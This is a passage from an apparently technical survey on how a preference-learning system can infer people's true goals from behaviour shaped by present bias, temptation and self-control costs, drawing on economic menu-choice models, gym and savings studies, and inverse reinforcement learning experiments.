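Alexander Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* shows how a wrong inference can lead to a harmful intervention. It simulates a dieter with two reward functions. The function for system 1, her fast and automatic responses, assigns 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie. The function for system 2, her slower deliberation, assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the smoothie.

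She maximises her system 2 reward minus the cost of self-control, which is ψ times the system 1 reward she gives up. For snacks within reach, the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she eats the donut if ψ is above 2. Delay makes self-control cheaper because she discounts system 1 rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step and system 2 rewards by only 0.99. If both snacks are t steps away and she has to choose now, she picks the kale as long as

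ψ ≤ 2 × (0.99/0.6)ᵗ.

The limit is 3.3 at one step and 5.4 at two steps. With ψ = 5, the value used in the simulations, she gives in to a donut in front of her but chooses kale when both foods are two steps away.

Peysakhovich placed one of each snack on a grid and simulated noisy walks from squares all over it. From a far corner, the dieter detours around the donut to reach the kale, but if she starts close to the donut, she eats it. An ordinary learner, given plenty of these walks and the true discount rates, inferred that she likes donuts, since a single reward function can't otherwise explain why she eats them when they are close. An assistant that relied on that estimate to choose between giving her a donut and giving her nothing would give her the donut. This would leave her 1 worse off by her system 2 rewards, which Peysakhovich treats as her true ones.

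The adapted algorithm still looks for the rewards that make the observed walks most probable, but with a different planner model. For each candidate pair of reward functions, it finds the best plan for system 1 alone. It then multiplies what each action gives up compared with that plan by ψ, subtracts the result from the action's system 2 reward, and solves the resulting problem in the ordinary way. Fitted to the same kind of walks, the algorithm estimated that donuts had a positive value for system 1 and a negative one for system 2, so an assistant using those estimates would leave the donut out.

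This version, which Peysakhovich calls naive, calculates the cost of self-control as if she will follow the system 1 plan from the next step onwards. His sophisticated version uses what she will actually do later. The sophisticated model still ranked the snacks correctly when he fitted it to walks by the naive dieter, but the naive model made the same kind of error as the ordinary learner when he fitted it to walks by the sophisticated dieter. So even a learner that models both systems can infer the wrong values if it assumes the wrong way of calculating this cost.

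### Naive and sophisticated walkers

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assumptions about the planner, using simulated hyperbolic discounters walking through small mazes. The learner inferred the rewards in each maze, then planned the best route for those inferred rewards. The table shows how much true reward that route earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect planning | Learner assumes softmax choice | Learner first studies mazes with known rewards |
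|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| Naive, with softmax noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated, with softmax noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |

Without noise, assuming perfect planning barely lowered the learner's score. The learner scored 87.3 with people who did plan perfectly, and it lost most of the remaining points because its neural network only approximated planning. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker who eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where that square is, and the learner needs to know little else to do well in these mazes.

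The bias lowered scores much more when people's choices were also noisy. A learner that assumed softmax choice scored 90.7 with noisy but consistent people, so time inconsistency reduced its score by 13 to 16 points. The learner in the last column avoided this loss by imitating the person's planning in 7,000 mazes whose rewards it already knew. Outside a simulation, a learner would rarely have comparable data.

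### What a noise setting can hide

The expense claims show that a learner can mistake present bias for carelessness. But a wrong noise setting does little damage if nothing else is wrong and the learner has plenty of data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the learner then infers the true rewards multiplied by a constant, which doesn't change the best plan. The error in the expense claims was worse because it doubled the inferred effort relative to the refund.

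With few observations, a wrong noise setting alone can distort the inferred rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating α, the person's level of rationality, does more harm than underestimating it. If α is set too high, the learner's model makes slips very unlikely, so a single slip counts as strong evidence against the true rewards.

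Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with low discount factors and let the learner estimate α from tasks with known rewards. The learner did better than with a default α of 1, but much worse than with the correct model of the bias. When the discount factor was 0.1, softmax choice fitted the behaviour almost perfectly, yet the learner couldn't recover the true rewards because many reward functions fitted about equally well.

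### How accurate the model has to be

Chan and colleagues found that a rough model is often good enough. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed softmax choice. A learner that mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did better than the one that assumed softmax choice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the planner model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. But the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observed.

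Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the rewards is provably at most a constant times the average divergence between the predicted and true choice probabilities. There is also a proven bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but it is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 for the learner's model and 0.9 for the person, the bound is 360. By comparison, predicting 50% for an option that a person picks 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.37. Simulations were more encouraging, since small errors in the discount factor led to small errors in the rewards.

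These simulations covered steady impatience rather than time inconsistency, and the guarantee doesn't extend to every present-biased person. The smoothness condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. A sophisticated planner can behave this way. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, such a planner starts a task for a reward of 9, refuses it for 10 and starts it for 11.

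A small error in the inferred rewards may have a larger effect in a new setting. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so they measured the error in the rewards rather than how well a plan based on them would do.

More recent work has focused on inferring a person's limitations along with her goals. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) used fewer than 100 steps of a navigation task to recover how quickly simulated people forgot things. In the road-crossing game that Kim and colleagues studied, simulated players trained on the assumption of full foresight stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than the real participants. Allowing for limited foresight reduced the gap to 4.9 points, though the inferred rewards stayed similar.

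That similarity is somewhat reassuring for games where mistakes have consequences within seconds. It is much weaker evidence about smoking or putting off paperwork, where the harm may come weeks or years later.

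## Inferring temptation from choices between menus

Someone who eats salad every day in a canteen that also serves cake may have no interest in cake, or she may struggle to refuse it. Her lunches are the same in both cases, so no planner model can recover the difference from them. Her choice of canteen is better evidence. If she walks further to one that serves the same salad but no cake, she is giving up time to avoid an option she wasn't going to take, which suggests that the cake tempts her.

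In economics, a menu is a set of options from which someone will choose later. A person's choice of a smaller menu is the kind of evidence that Abbring and colleagues thought might reveal more about present bias than exclusion restrictions do.

### Why anyone would want fewer options

Economists first used menu choice to study the opposite wish, to keep options open. Suppose someone books a restaurant without knowing what she will feel like eating. Half the time soup will be worth 10 to her and salad 4, and half the time the reverse. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analysed people like her, for whom a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. Someone who knows exactly what she will want values a menu as much as its best item,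 so she too has no reason to walk further to avoid an extra option such as cake.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, worked out what the longer walk reveals. In their model, a person chooses a menu in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and picks a meal from it at lunchtime. They make four assumptions about how she ranks menus:

- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons never run in a circle.
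- A tiny change to a menu never makes its value to her jump (continuity).
- If she prefers menu A to menu B, she also prefers a gamble between A and a third menu to the same gamble between B and that third menu. She doesn't mind whether the draw takes place before or after she picks her meal (independence).
- If A is at least as good as B, a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B (set betweenness).

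Only the last assumption is new. It follows if an option she doesn't choose can never help her and only the most tempting option on a menu can hurt her. Adding cake to a salad menu can then make the menu worse for her, but never worse than a menu with only cake, because she could always give in and eat the cake.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person satisfies all four assumptions exactly when there are two functions, u and v, such that the value of a menu A to her is

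max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

The function u gives an option's commitment value, which is its value when it is the only item on the menu. With one item, the two v terms cancel. The function v measures how tempting an option is. At lunchtime she picks the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option on the menu, resisting the most tempting one lowers her utility by the difference in v between the two.

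Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and one with only cake is worth 4. When both are available, u + v is 10 for salad and 9 for cake, so she eats the salad. But refusing the cake takes self-control, which lowers the menu's value by 5, to 5. If the cake's v rises to 8, its u + v is 12 and she eats it. This takes no self-control, and the menu is worth 4, the same as a menu with only cake.

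| Cake's v | Salad only | Both | Cake only | What she eats when both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Salad |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Salad |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Salad |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Cake |

A learner could measure these values with gambles. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the learner can set the salad-only menu at 10 and the cake-only menu at 4. If she is indifferent between the menu with both and a gamble with a 1/6 chance of the salad-only menu and a 5/6 chance of the cake-only menu, the menu with both is worth 10 × 1/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5.

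Gul and Pesendorfer's proof also shows how to measure a temptation that she always gives in to. The menu of salad and cake is worth 4 whether the cake's v is 8 or 80, so we can't learn v from that menu alone. But if she can resist a biscuit with u = 6 and v = 3, a menu of salad and biscuit is worth 7. Suppose the biscuit is then replaced with a closed box that contains a biscuit nine times in ten and the cake (v = 8) otherwise. The box has a u of 5.8 and a v of 3.5, so she still eats the salad, and the menu is worth 6.5. The one-tenth chance of cake lowered the menu's value by 0.5, so the cake's v must be 5 higher than the biscuit's. This relies heavily on independence, because a one-tenth chance of cake has to add exactly a tenth of the extra temptation.

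### Costly self-control or a change of mind

Strotz's planner wants one thing in the morning and another at lunchtime. She cares only about what she ends up eating, so if she is sophisticated, she avoids the cake menu only when she expects to eat the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has the same preferences all day. They cover both the menu and the meal, and she eats what she planned to eat from that menu. When self-control is too costly ever to use, she and Strotz's planner make the same choices, but they differ when she expects to resist:

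| Person | Her ranking of the menus | What she eats when both are available |
|---|---|---|
| Not tempted | Salad only = both > cake only | Salad |
| Tempted, with costly self-control | Salad only > both > cake only | Salad |
| Time-inconsistent and sophisticated | Salad only > both = cake only | Cake |
| Time-inconsistent and naive | Salad only = both > cake only | Cake |
| Unsure whether she will give in | Salad only > both > cake only | Sometimes cake |

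The second and last rows have the same ranking. Someone who can resist temptation without effort, but expects to eat the cake five times in six, also values the menu with both at 10 × 1/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2012 that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits a person who finds self-control effortless but is uncertain how tempted she will be. To tell the two kinds of person apart, a learner also needs to know what the person expects to choose, or what she does choose over many lunches.

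The difference matters to anyone trying to help her. Removing the cake raises the person whose self-control takes effort from 5 to 10, although she never eats it. A learner that counted only lapses would measure no benefit. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, makes the same point about smoking bans, which may help former smokers by making it easier not to smoke. A tax on cigarettes would do little for someone who already resists them.

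### More than one temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that set betweenness might fail if temptations add up or vary at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that such cases are common. In their example, a dieter prefers a menu of broccoli alone to one that adds either chocolate cake or crisps, and likes a menu with all three least. Set betweenness rules this out because the menu with all three combines the two-food menus, so it can't be worse than both.

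She may not know which craving she will have. Suppose broccoli has a u of 3 and a v of 2, and both snacks have a u of 0. On half of days she craves cake, which then has a v of 6 while crisps have a v of 0, and on the other half the values are reversed. If the menu offers broccoli and cake, she eats broccoli without effort on crisps days and gives in on cake days, so the menu is worth 1.5 on average. If it offers broccoli and both snacks, she gives in every day, so it is worth 0. Resisting two snacks at once may also be harder than resisting one.

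Their other example is a dieter who keeps low-fat frozen yogurt in the freezer because there is already ice cream in it. She would also rather have broccoli and yogurt available than yogurt alone. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this second preference implies that she would always choose broccoli over yogurt, so she would have no reason to buy yogurt when she has broccoli. The explanation is again that she is uncertain what she will want. On some days she wants broccoli, and on others yogurt is a compromise that keeps her from the ice cream. A learner using the simpler model would have to treat buying the yogurt as a mistake.

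Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker conditions. The first is that every menu contains an item the decision-maker would be at least as happy to have on its own. The second is based on the idea that if adding an option improves a menu, she must sometimes choose that option. If it is worse for her than the best item already there, she must strictly prefer having the best item alone. The resulting formula averages over possible temptations, each with its own probability and self-control cost, but keeps a single u, so she may be unsure what will tempt her but knows what is best for her. *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall, 2018) also lets her be unsure what is best for her. She then wants to keep her options open at first and to be able to commit herself later, before temptation arrives.

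Self-control may also get harder the more of it a person needs. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, allow for this by giving up independence. Suppose resisting a temptation gap of d costs d²/2, and the options are these:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 |
| Burger | 6 | 2 |
| Large burger | 0 | 4 |

She chooses salad over an ordinary burger because the salad is worth 10 − 2 = 8 after subtracting the effort of resisting the burger. When a large burger is also available, the salad is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the ordinary burger 6 − 2 = 4, so she chooses the ordinary burger. A learner that assumed a fixed ranking of options would probably treat this reversal as noise.

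### When the menu is the temptation

All of these models assume that the person isn't tempted when she chooses the menu. *Commitment and Self-Control* (Noor, 2005) questions this. A smoker deciding tonight whether to have cigarettes in the house tomorrow may already be tempted by the thought of smoking them, in which case deciding to keep them out would take self-control tonight. Noor points to alcoholics who want treatment with disulfiram, a drug that causes a reaction to even small amounts of alcohol, but don't keep taking it.

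In his model, she chooses between tomorrow's menus by maximising

δ × (Gul and Pesendorfer's value of the menu) + γ × (v of its most tempting item).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and γ is 0.8. If the cake's v is 5, a menu of only salad scores 9 and the menu with both scores 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, so she commits herself to salad even though she could have resisted the cake. If the cake's v is 8, the menu with both scores 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, so she refuses to commit, although without a commitment she will eat the cake tomorrow.

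This can make a learner get her values wrong, which is worse than missing a temptation. When the cake's v is 8, a menu of only cake also scores 10, so she would order cake for tomorrow even if she couldn't change the order later. A learner that inferred u from her choices between single-item menus would conclude that cake is worth more to her than salad.

Noor (2010), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, proposes using choices about the distant future instead. If lunch is t days away, salad's advantage in u counts for 6 × 0.9ᵗ and cake's advantage in v for 8 × 0.8ᵗ. Cake's advantage is larger one day ahead (6.4 against 5.4) and two days ahead (5.12 against 4.86). Salad's is larger from three days ahead, and the influence of temptation keeps shrinking relative to that of value. Noor therefore defines what a person thinks she should choose as the limit of her choices as the delay grows.

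This requires γ to be smaller than δ, so that temptation fades faster than value. It also requires stable circumstances. If she expects her tastes to have changed by next year, her choices for next year are weak evidence of what is best for her now. She may also choose badly for a distant date because she can't picture it clearly, as in Gabaix and Laibson's account of noisy foresight. A few weeks may be a better distance than a few years, but a learner can't determine from the model how far ahead to look.

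The timing of the question also matters because a person's doubts about her goals can be temporary. *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) models a person who is clear about her goals at first but doubts them when the chance to commit arrives. She declines to commit and then gives in to temptation. A learner that asked her only at the moment of commitment would record the doubts as her considered view.

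### Wrong predictions about temptation

A person's ranking of menus depends on what she expects to choose from them, and she may be wrong. Suppose the cake's v will be 8 at lunchtime, but in the morning she expects it to be 5. She thinks she will resist the cake, so she values the menu with both at 5 and ranks it above the cake-only menu. At lunchtime, she eats the cake. A learner would overestimate her self-control if it saw only her ranking, and would not know that she had meant to resist if it saw only what she ate.

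The two kinds of data together reveal the mistake. If she prefers a cake menu with salad added, she must expect to choose the salad at least sometimes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, applied this logic to Kreps's kind of uncertainty. They identified the conditions under which a person correctly anticipates her later choices, and those under which she overlooks some possibilities.

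Ahn, Iijima, Le Yaouanq and Sarver extended the approach to naivety about time inconsistency. Someone without self-control costs counts as naive if she values a menu more highly than having only the item she actually chooses from it. The naive planner in the earlier table meets this test because she values a menu of salad and cake as highly as salad alone, and then eats the cake. When self-control is costly, this comparison can miss naivety. Someone who expects resisting temptation to be hard may value the menu below the item she ends up choosing, even if she is too optimistic about whether she will resist. The learner can instead check whether she prefers a menu of cake and salad to cake alone but never chooses the salad when she has both.

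### A tempting story and a dull task

To test for costly self-control, researchers have to observe people who want to remove a temptation but then face it anyway. This rarely happens outside a laboratory, because people who choose a smaller menu usually get it. Toussaert created this situation with 120 subjects at New York University.

Each subject wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter read it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Subjects then learned about a tedious task, which was to watch a number that changed every second and type its latest value whenever a prompt appeared. There were five prompts, each worth $2 for a correct answer. A subject who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of them.

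Subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave a subject the free choice regardless of her ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those she had ranked higher. Toussaert also asked how many cents subjects would pay, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a higher-ranked menu. The last column of the table reclassifies subjects by those answers, treating two menus as equal if a subject would give up nothing to exchange one for the other.

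| Ranking | Share of subjects | Share after counting willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No story > free choice > story (costly self-control) | 36% | 23% |
| No story > free choice = story (expects to give in) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story = free choice > story (no temptation) | 9% | 30% |
| Free choice above both others (flexibility) | 34% | At least 17% |
| No story > story > free choice | 7% | 8% |

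If subjects had ranked the menus at random, about 8% would have had the self-control ranking. Forty-three subjects had it, and 42 of them predicted that somebody with the same ranking would resist the story. A correct guess earned $2. The computer gave 27 of the 43 the free choice, and one of them read the story. Among the other subjects with a free choice, a quarter read it.

This is good evidence that some people want to avoid temptations they expect to resist, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed present bias. It doesn't entirely rule out uncertainty about giving in as an explanation, because with one lapse among 27 people the true rate could be as high as 19%, and about a third of the 43 were less than sure they would resist. But those who were less sure weren't willing to pay more to remove the story. People who were curious about the story were willing to pay more, an average of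 20 cents against 7 cents for the rest. This fits a dislike of having to resist better than a fear of giving in.

Toussaert also looked for a direct effect of self-control on performance. Of the subjects with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. After she adjusted for how subjects had ranked the menus, the gap was 19 percentage points and only marginally significant.

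The results give less support to Gul and Pesendorfer's model as a description of everyone. At least 49 of the 120 first rankings violated set betweenness, mostly because the subject ranked the free choice above both of the others, as people in Kreps's model would. A learner that assumed set betweenness for the whole group would have to treat at least two-fifths of the 120 rankings as errors. Some probably were errors, since many subjects wouldn't pay a cent for the menu they had ranked first.

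The setting may also have made resistance unusually easy. Subjects ranked the menus and faced the temptation within two hours, and the task took most of their attention, with no other distractions. Reading the story had a stated price, while the harm from a cigarette is distant and vague. Toussaert suggests that models of costly self-control may suit familiar, stable situations with little delay, and that present bias with some naivety may suit less predictable ones.

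Other menu experiments have given mixed results. In a companion study, Toussaert offered people in a weight-loss challenge several lunch reimbursement schemes that covered different foods. Many wanted a scheme that excluded unhealthy food, and the mix of rankings was similar to the one in the laboratory, but she couldn't observe what they ate. Mark Dean and John McNeill had people choose between menus of work contracts and found no preference for commitment.

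## Measuring how well people foresee their own choices

When someone ranks menus in the morning, she relies on a prediction of what she will eat at lunchtime. A learner can test such predictions by asking for one and then watching what she does. The comparison shows how far β̂, the present bias she expects, is from her true β. The learner can also observe what she gives up to restrict her later choices, but this is evidence only about β̂, because nobody gives anything up to prevent a lapse she doesn't expect.

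### Predicted work and actual work

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both that day and on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived. They chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks for the same day than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83.

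People were always paid after they did the work. When they chose in advance, the work and the pay were both in the future, so β applied to both and cancelled out. When they chose on the day, they discounted only the pay and chose as if the wage were 17% lower. Varying the wage showed how many fewer tasks people would choose after a pay cut of that size.

People's predictions barely allowed for their present bias. Individual estimates in an earlier version of the paper imply that they understood 9 to 18% of it. With a β of 0.83, β̂ is then about 0.97 to 0.98. On these figures, someone who would choose 40 tasks in advance would predict doing a little over 39 on the day itself and then do about 36.

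This makes naivety look like a better default than sophistication, at least for chores. But Cerrone et al. (2026) point out that the estimate assumes people discount money and effort in the same way. When someone predicts what she will choose on the day, the effort will be immediate then and only the pay will be delayed, so her forecast depends on how much she expects to discount money. If she doesn't discount money at all, she could forecast her same-day work perfectly and still be naive about effort.

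Cerrone et al. separated present bias about effort from discounting of money in a three-day online experiment by paying everyone on the third day. On the first day, participants predicted how much work they would choose on the second day, both for that day and for the third. Someone who expects to be present-biased about effort predicts choosing less work for the second day than for the third. Comparing choices made on the payment day with earlier ones showed how participants discounted money.

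The 80 people in the main analysis chose 4.17 more tasks for a later day than for the same day, and predicted a gap of 3.09. For effort, the estimated β was 0.70 and β̂ was 0.80, so people foresaw about two-thirds of their bias. For money, both were 0.95. When Cerrone et al. used the same parameters for money and effort, β was 0.71 and β̂ was 0.74, which made people appear more aware of their bias.

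The sample was too small to settle the matter, since the estimate of 0.80 wasn't significantly different from either 0.70 (full sophistication) or 1 (full naivety). Unlike Cerrone et al., Augenblick and Rabin also reminded people of their predictions before they chose, which may have encouraged people to keep to them.

### What gym members pay per visit

The contract people choose can reveal how they expect to behave, without anyone having to ask them. DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three gyms in New England in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). At two of the gyms, anyone could buy ten visits for $100. The table covers members whose employers didn't subsidise their fees.

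| Contract | Average price per visit | Members who would have paid less with the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, first six months | $17.27 | 80% |
| Annual, first year | $15.22 | 76% |

The monthly members went 4.4 times a month on average. If a learner had only their contracts as data and assumed that they had forecast their own attendance accurately, it would infer that they went about twice a week.

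DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people at a shopping mall. Those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, compared with an average of 4.17 visits in the gyms' records. The records covered different people in a different state, so the comparison is only suggestive. But when told to assume they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass.

A sophisticated person might also choose a monthly contract, because free visits would encourage her to go more often. But she wouldn't put off cancelling for long. Members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member who rarely went would take about 5 days to cancel with a β of 0.8, and less than 15 days with a β of 0.5. A naive member with a β of 0.7 would take over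 60 days, which is close to the observed delay.

Other explanations fit only some of the evidence. Forgetting could delay a cancellation, but it wouldn't make someone choose an expensive contract. A dislike of paying per visit could explain that choice, but not why monthly members, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the forecasts at the mall.

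A serious remaining alternative explanation is that people may overestimate how efficiently they will get things done, which would produce the same mistakes without any present bias. Ericson and Laibson similarly ask how much of people's failure to predict their own procrastination comes from misjudging the effort required or forgetting what happened last time.

Gibson and co-authors tested a related explanation, that people expect to have more free time later than they will. They gave people information about their own past choices, which should affect someone who misjudges her schedule but not someone who simply dislikes immediate effort. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism about free time. A learner that lowers its estimate of β after every failed forecast would therefore overestimate present bias.

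### Deadlines and penalties that people choose

The executive students described earlier, who set themselves early deadlines, were in a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. Late papers lost marks, so a consistent student would have chosen the latest possible deadlines, since she could still hand her work in early. Choosing an earlier deadline suggests that a student didn't trust herself to hand work in early without it.

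Ariely and Wertenbroch also had 60 people proofread three texts. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another set its own, and a third had only a final deadline. People who set their own deadlines found more errors than those with only a final one, but fewer than those with evenly spaced ones. We'd expect this if they foresaw part of their procrastination. In a later field experiment, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) also found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines among students, but the deadlines didn't increase the share of tasks they completed.

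A commitment that is too weak can leave a person worse off than no commitment. *When Commitment Fails* describes a trial that offered randomly selected low-income people a savings account with regular instalments. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. The account greatly increased bank savings on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

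Suppose a deposit means giving up spending worth 8 when it is due for savings worth 10 later. A client has β = ½ and β̂ = 0.7. She chooses a penalty of 2, payable later, because she expects to compare 0.7 × (10 + 2) = 8.4 with 8 and make the deposit. When it is due, she compares ½ × 12 = 6 with 8, keeps the money and owes the penalty. She would have needed a penalty of 6 to make the deposit. The learner can infer from her choice of contract that β̂ is below 1. Her failure to deposit suggests that β is lower than β̂, unless something unexpected made the deposit harder.

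### Why people refuse to bind themselves

A consistent person and a fully naive one would both turn this contract down. Each expects to make the deposit without a penalty, so signing would gain her nothing and could cost her money if something went wrong. A refusal therefore doesn't show which she is.

Even someone who knows exactly how biased she is may refuse a commitment if she is uncertain about the future. Suppose a gym visit has a later benefit of 10, and each day's effort is 2, 8 or 14 with equal probability. With β = β̂ = ½, she goes only on the easiest days, for an average gain of about 2.7 a day. Going on the medium days as well would raise this to about 3.3. But a commitment to go every day would include the days when the effort is 14 and reduce her average gain to 10 − 8 = 2, so she would refuse it even if it were free.

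If the effort were always 8, she would never go unless she had committed to it, and the same contract would gain her 2 a day. Her bias and her awareness of it are the same in both cases, and only the value of flexibility differs. This may partly explain why most of the Berkeley subjects studied by Augenblick and colleagues wouldn't pay even 25 cents to make their advance plans more binding. Optimism about free time would also reduce demand for commitment, since someone who expects a quiet week sees little need for a penalty.

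### Commitments in both directions

The opposite problem is that people accept commitments they have no use for. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that paid them only if they went often enough, instead of the same money with no conditions. Many accepted, but about half of those who did also accepted a contract that paid only if they went *less* often.

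Present bias about exercise can't easily explain why someone would accept both a contract that penalises her for missing exercise sessions and one that penalises her for attending them. If she expects to skip too many sessions, she has no reason to penalise herself for attending. More plausible explanations are that she misunderstood the offer, chose carelessly or felt she ought to say yes. A time-consistent person should never accept such a contract, so any mistakes she makes add to the apparent demand for commitment rather than averaging out.

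Carrera and colleagues also gave some members information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, and this reduced demand for the contracts. A learner that took acceptance as a measure of awareness would have expected demand to rise. Demand may have fallen because members who learned how biased they were realised that they would miss the target anyway. The saver above would also refuse a penalty of 2 if she knew that her β was ½.

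These results weaken the case for measuring sophistication by take-up. A learner that sees someone accept a commitment should at least check whether she would turn down the opposite one.

### What a bonus is worth to her

Carrera and colleagues instead asked people how much they valued a bonus for each future visit, and compared the answers with how often they expected to go. A bonus leaves people free to skip a visit on a bad day, so uncertainty doesn't deter them as it does with a strict commitment.

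Suppose a visit has a later benefit worth $10 to someone, and the effort on any day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. She has β̂ = 0.8, so she expects to go when the effort is below 0.8 × $10 = $8, which is 12 days out of 30 on average. With a bonus of $2 a visit, paid later, she expects to go when the effort is below 0.8 × $12 = $9.60, which is 14.4 days out of 30 on average.

She therefore expects to collect $28.80. She also expects to make 2.4 extra visits, on days when the effort averages $8.80. Each extra visit brings a benefit of $10, so she gains $1.20 a visit, or $2.88 in total. The bonus is therefore worth $31.68 to her if she names her price in advance and pays later.

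A consistent person with the same two forecasts would pay about $26.40. She would value the bonus on her first 12 visits at the full $24. The 2.4 extra visits weren't worth making without the bonus, so the effort of making them offsets about half of the $4.80 they earn her. The first person would pay $5.28 more, which shows a desire for help to go more often. Random mistakes can raise or lower a person's stated price, so they tend to cancel out over many people, unlike mistakes about a commitment contract.

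A fully naive person would show no such difference. With the same benefit and effort, she would expect to make 15 visits without the bonus and 18 with it, and would value the bonus exactly as a consistent person would. To tell the two apart, the learner has to observe how often each actually goes.

### A protocol for a preference learner

The learner first asks the person to choose how much work she wants to do, while both the effort and the reward are still in the future. Her choice should have a real chance of taking effect, and preferably be certain to, because Reddinger found much stronger present bias when consequences were certain.

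**The learner should ask for a forecast separately from a preference.** "How often do you want to go?" and "How often will you go?" are different questions. A small reward for accuracy encourages a person to think about what she will do. Cerrone et al. paid 20 pence if one randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of the actual choice. A large reward would give her a reason to make the forecast come true, turning it into a commitment. The learner shouldn't remind her of the forecast before she acts.

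The learner should ask for plans and choices under similar circumstances. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted 4 to 12% fewer tasks when they had just finished working than when they were about to start. If the learner asks for a plan before work and a choice after it, tiredness will look like present bias.

The learner asks a person the most she would pay for a bonus paid for each visit, under rules that make an honest answer her best one. It also asks how many visits she expects to make with and without the bonus. It then assigns bonuses of different sizes at random and records her visits directly instead of asking her to remember them. Cerrone et al. cite evidence that people who overstate their past attendance are also less aware of their time inconsistency.

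**Fitting β, β̂ and the reward together.** Suppose the person in the last example has a true β of ½. She forecasts 12 visits without a bonus but makes only 7.5. In the experiment, she needs a bonus of $6 to reach 12 visits, and $9.20 to reach the 14.4 she forecast for a bonus of $2. Going from 12 to 14.4 visits therefore takes $2 in her forecasts and $3.20 in practice, so β/β̂ = 2/3.2 = 0.625.

If b is the later benefit of a visit, her forecast without a bonus matches her behaviour with $6, so β̂b = β(b + 6). This gives b = 10. Her price for the bonus implies that the extra visits take $8.80 of effort on average. The effort of these visits lies between 10β̂ and 12β̂, so β̂ is about 8.80/11 = 0.8, and the equation then gives β = 0.5. A learner that assumed she was consistent, and knew how effort varied, would have put the benefit of a visit at only $5.

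Real answers would be much noisier. The learner should calculate how probable each combination of β, β̂ and b makes her plans, forecasts, prices and visits. The table shows which planner each pattern favours.

| Her forecasts | Her price for the bonus | Planner that gains support |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | What a consistent person would pay | Consistent |
| Accurate | Higher | Sophisticated |
| Too high | Higher | Partially naive |
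| Too high | What a consistent person would pay | Naive, or consistent but too optimistic about time or effort |

For the last row, the learner can show her how her earlier forecasts turned out, then ask her to plan ahead and forecast again. If she now plans fewer visits because she realises how busy she will be, that is evidence of optimism. If she still wants to go just as often but offers more for the bonus, she has probably learned something about her self-control, and the learner should lower β̂ without lowering its estimate of what a visit is worth to her.

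## Inferring preferences from addictive consumption

People who get a bonus for going to the gym may keep going after the bonus ends, because exercising is easier once they are used to it. Smoking changes people's tastes much more than exercise does. A learner that treats a smoker's taste for cigarettes as fixed will confuse how much she values smoking with how much she has already smoked.

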